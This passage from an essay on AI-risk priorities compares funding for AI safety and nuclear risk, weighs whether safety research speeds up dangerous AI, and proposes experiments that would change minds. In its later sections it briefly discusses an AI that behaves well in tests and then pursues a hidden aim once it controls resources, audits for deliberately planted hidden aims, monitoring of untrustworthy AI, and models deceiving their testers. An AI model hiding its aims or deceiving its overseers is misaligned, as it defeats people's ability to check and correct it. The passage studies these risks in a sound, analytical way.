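The middle term is tractability, which is the same quantity as the effectiveness of spending in Jones's model. The last term is neglectedness, since a dollar increases a small field's funding by a larger percentage than a big field's.

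Comparing AI with nuclear weapons shows how much depends on how neglected a field is. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, a fundraising page, says that about 0.005 per cent of philanthropy goes to nuclear risk. Americans give away roughly $600 billion a year, so that would be about $30 million if the figure refers to American giving. AI safety now gets about 60 times as much, so an extra dollar would increase nuclear risk funding by a percentage about 60 times as large as it would AI safety funding.

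In 2022 the superforecasters thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. On their figures, a dollar spent on AI safety does more to prevent extinction than a dollar spent on nuclear risk only if AI risk is at least 12 times as tractable. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, which they thought nuclear weapons were twice as likely as AI to cause, AI risk would have to be 120 times as tractable.

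This exaggerates the case for nuclear work, because governments spend far more than charities on arms control and inspections. But nobody has measured how tractable either problem is, and a guess can easily be wrong by a factor of 12. People who have spent their careers on a problem are also likely to overestimate its tractability. The test can then produce a ranking that looks precise but mostly reflects the guess.

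Asking more experts helps only a little. In early 2025, RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 American specialists to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The specialists doubted that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and grew more doubtful as the rounds went on. Eighteen months later, politicians of both parties responded to Coxon's warning within days. Congress still hasn't passed a broad law, so the specialists may turn out to be right. But political feasibility can change much faster than a research programme can.

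A better way to learn which problems are tractable is to try several small projects and see which make progress. A funder who spent $1 million on each of ten ideas could learn enough to spend the next $100 million well. This works for air cleaners because researchers can measure their effect on infections within a winter. It works less well for aligning superintelligence, because methods that succeed on today's systems may not work on superintelligent ones.

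### Can safety research make AI more dangerous?

Research that makes an AI follow instructions also makes it easier to sell, as training on human ratings did. Better products bring in more money, which companies can spend on more capable models. Tests for dangerous abilities can also create an information hazard by showing others what is possible.

The value of a safety project depends partly on whether it brings dangerous AI forward. Suppose other research lowers the remaining risk by a tenth each year, or about 5 per cent every six months. A project that cuts the risk by 5 per cent but brings dangerous AI forward by six months does no good overall, because it leaves six months less for that other research.

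The usual reply is that commercial research is so much larger that safety research will rarely speed up AI by anything like six months, and that companies would have found the useful ideas anyway. Dafoe guesses that training on human ratings might have come a couple of years later without safety researchers, which counts against this reply because that is a long time in AI. But companies would have tried other ways to improve their products in the meantime, so the field as a whole would have been delayed less than that one method.

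The objection is therefore a good reason to choose projects carefully, but not to give up safety research. Protecting models from theft or finding hidden data centres does little to make an AI more capable, so funders who favour differential technological development should prefer such work. The choice is harder for research on monitoring an untrustworthy AI, because a reliable method reduces the danger from each use but may also lead a company to use that AI sooner and more widely.

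### Findings that would change people's minds

Some people may not change their minds, whatever researchers find. Nielsen observes that those who worry about extinction tend to expect science to discover a cheap way to cause mass destruction one day, while those who don't expect this tend to dismiss the worry. He suspects that training explains much of the difference. Physicists and chemists have a sense that many economists lack of how much may remain undiscovered in the physical world.

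Nielsen also explains why people who worry about superintelligence find it hard to prove in detail that it could kill everyone. If a person can describe exactly how it would do so, the plan doesn't require a superintelligence. Anyone who found a workable plan would be wise not to publish it. And a convincing warning might lead people to prevent the disaster it predicted.

Narrower findings are easier to get. A sceptic should worry much more if an AI behaved well in every test and then, once it controlled money or machines, pursued an aim it had hidden. The break-ins of 2026 fell well short of that.

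If auditors could reliably find hidden aims in AI models, people who want a long pause would have less reason to worry. To test this, one team could secretly train harmful aims into models and another could try to find them. If the auditors found all 300 of 300 planted aims, they could be fairly confident that they would miss fewer than one in a hundred of the same kind. Aims that arise by accident might be harder to find than planted ones, and the result would be convincing only if it held as models became more capable.

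The most useful experiment for inevitabilists would test inspections. A government could hide a thousand chips in an ordinary building, start a training run and challenge inspectors to find it. If inspectors regularly succeeded, that would weaken the claim that nobody can enforce a ban, though governments would still have to want one. Anyone whose plan depends on a treaty should be troubled if the inspectors regularly failed.

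Someone who would launch superintelligence soon because people are dying should reconsider if ordinary medicine begins to slow ageing, or if safety research turns out to be making steady progress. Either could lengthen the best delay in Bostrom's calculations. Researchers could start to measure safety progress by keeping a few old models, applying the newest safety methods to them each year, and recording how much less often the models deceive their testers.
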